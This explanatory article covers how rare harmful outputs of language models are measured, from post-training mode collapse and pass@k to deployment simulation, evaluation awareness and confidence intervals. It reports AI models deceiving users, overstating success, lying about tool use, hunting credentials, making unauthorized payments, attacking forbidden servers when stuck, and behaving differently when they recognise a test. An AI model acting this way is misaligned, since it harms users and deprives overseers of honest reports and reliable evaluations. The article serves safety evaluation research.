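If developers train each new model only on the previous model's output, the outputs can become less varied even when every model fits its training data well. *Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R* demonstrates this with a normal distribution. A program draws a sample, calculates its mean and standard deviation, draws a new sample from the normal distribution with those values, and repeats. The standard deviation drifts towards zero.

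The outputs narrow because a sample's standard deviation is slightly too small on average, and the error compounds with each round. Given the known size of this bias, the average standard deviation should fall to about 6% of its original value after 100 rounds of 10 draws each, to 78% with 100 draws per round, and to 97.5% with 1,000.

Rare outputs can vanish faster than the overall spread suggests. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. If the sample misses it, a model that copied the sample's frequencies would never produce that output, and neither would any of its successors. Harmful outputs are as likely to be lost this way as equally rare good ones.

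*Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R* rightly calls the setup "highly artificial". When developers add original data in each round, the missing outputs can return. But training one model on another's answers is common, and a single round can have a large effect if those answers are already narrow, as the Olmo 3 results below suggest.

### Optimizing a reward

After pretraining, developers usually adjust the model with further training, called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model they started with. They then maximize

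average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, explain:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reward is the score itself, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying this distribution by exp(score/β) gives another normal distribution with mean μ + σ²/β and the same variance, so the distribution shifts upwards without narrowing.

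Reweighting model A's outputs by score, with β at 37.5, raises its average from 70 to 76, the same as model B's. Two different ways of using a score are to generate four responses and keep the best, or to generate four numerical predictions and average them.

| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Below 40 | Above 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A unchanged | 70 | 15 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
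| Exponential reweighting | 76 | 15 | 0.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of four | 85.4 | 10.5 | 0.3 in a million | 17.8% |
| Average of four | 70 | 7.5 | 32 in a million | 0.04% |

Reweighting and picking the best both thin the lower tail and thicken the upper one. Only averaging thins both. Essays can't be averaged, so the last row averages their scores instead. Picking the best of four halves the variance but makes outstanding responses nearly four times as common, so a fall in variance alone doesn't mean that the upper tail has shrunk.

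This assumes that the reward measures what matters. For model C, reweighting with β = 37.5 would cut disasters, which score 10, from 1 in 1,000 responses to about 1 in 6,000, while raising the average by less than two points. If the grader scored disasters like typical responses, the disaster rate would hardly change. If it scored them 95, they would become about 60% more common. Reward training can be very good at removing rare harms that the grader recognizes, but it doesn't protect against harms that the grader misses.

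### When reward training concentrates probability

Real scores needn't follow a bell curve, and a small β can concentrate nearly all the probability on one kind of answer, or strategy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower limit on the highest-scoring strategy's share of the probability. If that strategy starts with a 10% share and scores at least 1 point more than every other strategy, and β is 0.1, it ends up with at least 99.96%.

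*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents such a collapse because every output possible under the reference model remains possible. Both results are correct, but a strategy with a 0.04% share has disappeared for most practical purposes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty merely opposes.

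The choice of reward matters as much as β. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two groups of desired outputs and a higher reward for outputs that the reference model produces too rarely. The best solution then matches both groups exactly.

The same paper shows that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing KL(model ‖ ideal solution). This reverses the order of the KL divergence in log loss and has the opposite effect on a model with limited capacity. It penalizes the model much more for producing outputs that the ideal solution rarely produces than for missing outputs. If the ideal solution had two groups at −2 and 2, the best-fitting single bell curve would cover one and miss the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this mode seeking. It also argues, however, that reinforcement learning tends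 to preserve a model's earlier knowledge, since the model can improve its responses to the new task without disturbing the rest.

With a pass-or-fail reward, such as a check of a mathematical answer, the ideal solution boosts every correct response by the same factor, so the correct responses keep their relative frequencies. With β at 0.5, a problem that the model solved 1% of the time rises to 6.9%, and one that it solved 10% of the time rises to 45%. The success rate doesn't fall on any problem. Any loss among correct answers must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal. Real training changes the responses to many prompts at once through shared parameters and samples only a few responses to each prompt, and developers often drop the penalty.

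### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Researchers can measure each stage separately only if the developer releases the models in between, as the makers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from programming to creative writing. It measures the diversity of 16 responses to each prompt by their wording, meaning, logical disagreement and effective number of different responses.

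Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through three stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model on example answers with log loss. Preference training then makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. The last stage is reinforcement learning, and the six RL-Zero versions went through only this stage. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

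| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity here came from imitating examples, and very little came from reinforcement learning, which people often blame for narrow outputs. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models. Instruct's fine-tuning began with the fine-tuned Think model and used more varied sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. A later training stage can therefore widen a model's outputs again. But the two versions differ in more than the number of sources, so the comparison doesn't prove that the sources caused the recovery.

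The loss was mainly in diversity of meaning. On a creative-writing task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model acting as judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero versions kept almost all the diversity on this task but were preferred in only about half of comparisons.

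Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the lost diversity was just a loss of wrong answers, which is harmless. They used six tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, about 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test and 57–64% on mathematics, compared with 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. The rest of the loss reflects fewer errors, and so a thinner lower tail.

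The narrowing among correct answers makes voting among a model's answers less useful. On a set of grade-school word problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think already solved 93% of the problems on the first try, so it had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two versions that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for the version with twice the diversity among its correct answers, and by 7 points for the other.

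Telling Think to answer without first reasoning in writing doesn't restore the diversity. It lowered accuracy by up to 32% and left the answers about as similar as before. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, but the base model's developers recommend a temperature of 1, so the comparison probably understates how varied the base model's answers are in normal use.

### Larger models

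Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that larger models produce more varied outputs than smaller ones before post-training, but less varied outputs after it. If limited capacity were the main cause of narrow outputs, larger models should be more varied both before and after. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of every story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and they measured how varied the labels were.

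Larger base models wrote more varied stories, which partly supports the capacity argument. But the versions tuned to follow instructions wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the larger tuned models were generally the least varied. Asking a model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, increased variety but did not close the gap. With the second method, the variety of the Llama models' stories stayed roughly constant as model size increased, instead of falling.

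Springer and colleagues' explanation is that post-training examples cover a narrow range of content, and larger models imitate them more closely. In their own training runs, models that fitted the examples better or had seen more of them wrote less varied stories. This is compatible with log loss having no built-in bias against tails, because a model that accurately copies a narrow dataset will have narrow outputs.

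They also tried a remedy in which the model learns during pretraining to write a short description of a text's topic and content before the text itself. Fine-tuning then teaches it how to answer given such a description, without changing how it chooses descriptions. A model with 2.5 billion parameters trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. This is fairly good evidence that the content of the fine-tuning examples caused the loss of diversity, at least for models of this size.

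### Success on one try and on many

The Olmo 3 results suggest that reinforcement learning does little to narrow a model's outputs, but a large debate about mathematics and programming has pointed the other way. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For large k, the measure depends mostly on problems that the model solves rarely, so it tests the upper tail.

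Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with automatically checked answers in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. The table shows results on 500 similar problems for the base model, the model trained with GRPO (a standard reinforcement learning method), and the model trained with their own modified method.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
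| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Modified method | 75.6% | 86.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% |

GRPO raised accuracy on the first attempt by 13 points, but the base model was ahead by the eighth attempt. On AIME 2025, a harder contest, GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) from 7.4% to 10.8% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) from 53.3% to 46.7%. AIME has 30 problems, so the drop in pass@256 is two problems.

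*What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the damage occurs on prompts where the base model can find a correct answer but usually gives a wrong one. Training can then commit the model to the wrong answer.

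Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that some loss is unavoidable, assuming that the model chooses among fixed strategies shared across all problems and that each strategy is the only one that can solve some of them. Suppose one strategy always solves 70% of the problems, another always solves the other 30%, and the base model uses each half the time. It solves 50% of the problems on one attempt and 99.9% within ten. If training shifts the split to 90–10 in favor of the first strategy, the model solves 66% on one attempt but only about 90% within ten.

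The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Liu shows that the loss disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others everywhere, and that it can disappear even when every strategy is the best at something. The proof also assumes that the model can't learn a new strategy or get better at an old one. The two sides disagree about exactly that assumption, so the theorem can't settle their dispute.

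Evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely next token, solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 random attempts, so training had mostly made existing solutions more likely. These problems were fairly easy, since the base model's average success rate on them was already 23.5%. The paper also reports a modest gain from much longer training, which it attributes to better reasoning.

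Chen and colleagues found that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But the base model solved a larger number that the trained model failed, so the overall score hid the gains. They attribute this to standard training continuing on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's outputs on a few solutions. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

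Some experiments contradict the general pattern. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. Pass@32 fell only when they fine-tuned the model on example solutions first, which fits the Olmo 3 results. However, they tested no more than 32 attempts, and a loss might appear with more. *KARL* (2026) trained agents that search for information and found that each round of training improved the best result among k attempts, at every k tested.

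Developers can also change what they reward. Matrenok and colleagues show that training for pass@k is equivalent to ordinary training with a stronger penalty on problems the model already solves reliably. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different objective and reports higher pass@k than the base model in most of its tests, even for very large k. The modified method in the table skips most problems the model already solves. It matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four tests, but on two of them its first-attempt accuracy was more than two points below the best competing method's.

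## Choosing the harmful event and the prompts

How often a model does harm depends on its training and settings, what people ask it, and what counts as harm. A claim such as "this model does harm once in 10,000 responses" has no definite meaning until the evaluator specifies the harmful event, its severity threshold, the prompt distribution, and the model's settings. Any of these choices can change the rate by more than switching models would.

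### The event and its threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, shows how much the threshold matters. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step. A monitoring model then looked for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user or getting around a restriction, and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

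Astra scored 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks, often for actions like overstating its success. It scored 3 or higher on only 34 tasks, or 0.063%. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Depending on the threshold, then, Astra misbehaved on about one task in seven or about one in 1,600.

Sol's figures were 19.46% and 0.135%, so Astra did better at both levels. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. An evaluator who cared mainly about stolen credentials might rank Sol above Astra.

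The event also needs a unit, such as a response or a user. Williams and colleagues grade only the last response in each replayed conversation and give rates per 100,000 responses. A rate per user would be much higher. Someone who receives 1,000 responses, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one harmful response.

### The model's settings

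Because temperature changes how often rare outputs appear, a harm rate measured at one temperature doesn't carry over to another. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the conversation, can matter just as much. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, with and without instructions about when to ask the user for approval. Without those instructions, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With them, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The instructions alone reduced the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from more than five to less than three.

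Safeguards outside the model have a similar effect. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several configurations of the same model. An early one, with the separate filters for biological content turned off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Every configuration with the full production safeguards refused them. The unfiltered rate is useful for judging the model itself and the filtered rate for judging the product people use, but reporting one as the other would be badly wrong.

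Tools belong in the description too, since a model can't delete a file that it has no way to reach.

### Where the prompts come from

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In a test reported by OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the permitted targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra's rate of attacking forbidden targets in actual use also depends on how often users write each kind of instruction, so neither result alone is an estimate of that rate.

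Hand-written tests like this one can put a model in situations that are rare or have not yet occurred, so they are good for finding out whether it will do something at all. For example, OpenAI placed a vulnerable server that was off limits next to extremely hard hacking problems. Sol attacked the server in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. This is strong evidence that Sol takes forbidden shortcuts when it is stuck, but it doesn't show how often Sol does this in ordinary use. OpenAI also warns that Astra's result doesn't establish that it would respect every such boundary elsewhere.

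Adversarially selected prompts are ones that have already caused trouble or were designed to cause it. OpenAI builds some of its standard safety tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests are useful for checking whether fixes work. OpenAI reports that, in its work on long-running agents, doing better on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in deployment.

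Testing models on prompts that an old model failed can exaggerate progress, through regression to the mean. A new model with equally common but different weaknesses will do better on those prompts than the old model did. The old model might also do better on a second attempt, since some of its failures were unlucky samples.

Evaluators can instead have a language model write the prompts. Synthetic prompts are cheap to produce, involve no private data and can target a particular danger. Their main weakness is the narrowing described above. A model asked to imitate users may produce many polite, clear requests and very few from people who are delusional, mix three languages or have been arguing with the chatbot for weeks.

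Suppose one user in 500 writes in an unusual way that gives a 1 in 20 chance of a harmful response, and nobody else is at risk. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. If this kind of writing is only a tenth as common in the synthetic prompts, the measured rate will be 1 in 100,000. Generating more prompts from the same source won't correct the underestimate.

Real conversations include unusual users, so evaluators don't have to imagine them. Evaluators can replay recent private traffic or, if they don't have access to it, use public chat logs.

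### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI published its method for replaying traffic, deployment simulation, in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep what came before each message and discard what came after.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
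4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, eleven of which covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine covered deceptive or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

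Their distribution of ChatGPT prompts leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. People with sensitive or dangerous requests may well be more likely to use temporary chats. If so, the sample misses some of the traffic that matters most for rare harm.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured their own method.

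### How accurate the forecasts were

Developers need to know which problems a new model will make worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's existing test of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They could compare the two methods on 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

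Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremist content. None of the models gave an extremist response to these prompts, so the prompts could not show a change in either direction. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so the simulation did better only on large changes.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of 10 for a true rate of 20 is as wrong as one of 100 for 200. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates ranged from around 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, and a method that only distinguished common problems from rare ones would also show a high correlation. The median error is more informative, and OpenAI reports it as a factor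 of 1.5.

The previous-rate baseline, which uses each rate from the last model as the prediction for the new one, is a harder comparison. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
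| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues used log loss to score the simulation and the previous-rate baseline. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It was closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. The average matters because nobody knows in advance which categories will change. However, the baseline can never predict a change, and getting warning of changes is the main reason to test a new model.

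The average loss has the same weakness as an average score, because common categories dominate it. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Extremism barely affects the average, even though the forecast there was too low by a factor of more than three.

### The calculator-hacking miss

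Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had used it to search. This became about three times as common with GPT-5.4, although the simulation had predicted that it would become much rarer. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. This removes any effect of changes in what users ask, so any remaining difference must come from the replay. Most of the largest errors, including this one, appeared to come mainly from the replay. The team suspects the main fault was running the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect replay environment.

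This is encouraging, since software is easier to fix than a shift in what users want. But an evaluator who saw only the forecast of 1.7 could not have known it was wrong.

Tools are the hardest part to replay because websites and files change, and an unreleased model could do damage if it acted on live systems. In tests with internal coding tasks, Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' outputs. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only access to online services. If the replay were impossible to tell from the real record, a judging model would pick it over the real record 50% of the time. The judging model picked the replay 49.5% of the time with these resources and 11.6% without them.

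### What outsiders can learn from public logs

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given problem 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance.

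Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five OpenAI models on WildChat and found that 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations were with models released years earlier.

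Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for problems involving tools and long tasks than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. WildChat can therefore support rough estimates for ordinary chat, but hardly any conclusions about agents.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared rankings from WildChat with rankings from Petri, a tool that generates synthetic conversations to look for high-stakes misconduct such as deception or resisting oversight. For 11 models, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. One explanation is that a model's everyday behaviour predicts its behaviour in dangerous situations. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as made-up facts or poorly judged refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. If the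 second is, then even a test aimed at rare harm can measure mostly common faults when its results are averaged.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness," and Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

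| Conversations | Classified as a test | Remarks about an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

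Scheming means covertly working against the developers' intentions, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The mathematics results also show that being able to recognize a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted.

Even so, this can bias any estimate of a tail. Suppose a model does serious harm once in 1,000 responses in real use, but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. An evaluator would measure a rate of 1 in 100,000, and more sampling would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

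The error can also go the other way. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the UK institute's hacking test, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

Evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert misconduct, and removing that reasoning increased it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance, and another in which models' stated awareness had little effect. These results are reassuring about common behaviour, but much less so about rare harm.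 If the gap is measured in percentage points, a gap of 1 point is a thousand times a harm rate of 1 in 100,000.

Replayed traffic reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In the table, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, but in practice a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues found that traces of the older model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed after they had regenerated up to nine of the final messages.

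Astra's results fit this. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the other two. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The ranking of the two models therefore seems more reliable than either model's rate.

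*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the suspicions of being tested that another developer's model expressed in safety tests and in real use, and warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts to some degree.

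More realistic tests may not solve the problem for the worst harms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of these harms could arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model could therefore identify such a task as a likely test, however realistic its details are.

### Failures too rare to replay

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which could make it possible to detect rarer failures.

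Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and they conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 responses. That conclusion assumes that the automated search detects anything that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this is that the search would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but that problem was fairly common.

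Replaying more past conversations would eventually reveal a one-in-10-million failure that ordinary requests can trigger, but not a failure that depends on a tool the earlier model didn't have, because none of those conversations use that tool.

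## Counting rare outputs by repeated sampling

Once an evaluator has defined the harmful event and fixed the prompts and the model's settings, the obvious way to measure the harm rate is to sample many responses and count the harmful ones. This works well for failures that occur once in a hundred or a thousand responses. For much rarer failures the count is usually zero, but a zero count still puts an upper limit on the rate.

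### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing n harmless responses, the evaluator can ask which values of p would have made that result unlikely. With a cut-off of 5%,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of a model's n sampled responses is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful responses is about 3/n, where 3 is the rounded value of −ln 0.05 (2.996). So 1,000 clean responses rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. Model C, which causes a disaster once in 1,000 responses on average, would still produce 1,000 clean responses 37% of the time.

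95% confidence means that the calculated limit will fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.3% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/n.

| True rate | Chance of a failure in 1,000 responses | Clean responses needed to rule the rate out | Responses needed to measure it to about ±10% |
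| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | about 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | about 3 million | 100 million |

Measuring a failure rate takes far more responses than ruling it out. The standard error of a count of rare failures is roughly the square root of the count, so a standard error of 10% of the count requires about 100 failures.

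The limit 3/n is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. The natural estimate after zero failures is zero, but dividing by zero makes it impossible to calculate how many times more common a failure has become. Williams and colleagues therefore calculate rates as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N is the number of responses. For zero failures in 100,000 responses, this gives about 0.5 per 100,000, while the 95% upper limit is 3 per 100,000.

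### Exact intervals for a few failures

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for average scores on large benchmarks, where it works well, but it is unreliable for rare failures. With no failures in 1,000 responses, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that the model never fails. With one failure, the interval runs from −0.1% to 0.3%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

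The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the probabilities of the counts themselves. If the evaluator saw k failures, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For 1,000 responses:

| Failures | Estimated rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.37% |
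| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.024% to 0.72% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

The upper limit for zero failures is 0.37% rather than 0.3% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. An evaluator who only wants an upper limit can use 3/n.

These intervals are wide. Angell and colleagues give the example of ten failures in 10,000 responses, an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000. The exact interval runs from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. Comparisons between models are even less certain. If two equally safe models produced six failures in total across equally large samples, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur 22% of the time.

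### More prompts or more responses to each

These calculations assume that responses are independent. For the overall rate, this holds if the evaluator draws a fresh prompt at random for every response, but not if the evaluator draws 10 prompts and collects 100 responses to each. Suppose one prompt in ten always produces a harmful response and the others never do. There is a 35% chance that the 10 prompts include none of the harmful ones, and the evaluator then sees 1,000 harmless responses from a model with a harm rate of 10%.

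Miller makes the same point about average scores. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives the wrong standard error, and the evaluator should average the answers to each question first. With n prompts and K responses to each,

variance of the estimated average = (B + W/K)/n

Here B is the variance between the prompts' expected scores and W is the average variance among responses to the same prompt, the same two parts that Wang separates. If the evaluator can afford T responses in total, n is T/K and the formula becomes

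variance of the estimated average = (K × B + W)/T

Raising K can only increase this. As *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) concludes from the same formula, the best plan is to sample one response to each of as many prompts as possible, provided that adding prompts takes no extra resources.

Adding prompts often takes work, because an expert has to write them. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four halves it, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions, with one answer each, also halves it. For large datasets and tight budgets, *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability,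 recommends testing at least three phrasings of each question, to get a usable estimate of the variance, and then covering as many questions as the budget allows.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. It changes the model's behaviour, and it can turn variation within questions into variation between them, which sampling more answers per question can't reduce. The objection is stronger for rare harm, since a low temperature can keep the model from producing the outputs that the evaluator is trying to count.

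### Two models with the same average

Sampling one response per prompt is the best way to estimate an average, but it usually misses prompts that fail rarely. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, for example, will almost always pass a single try.

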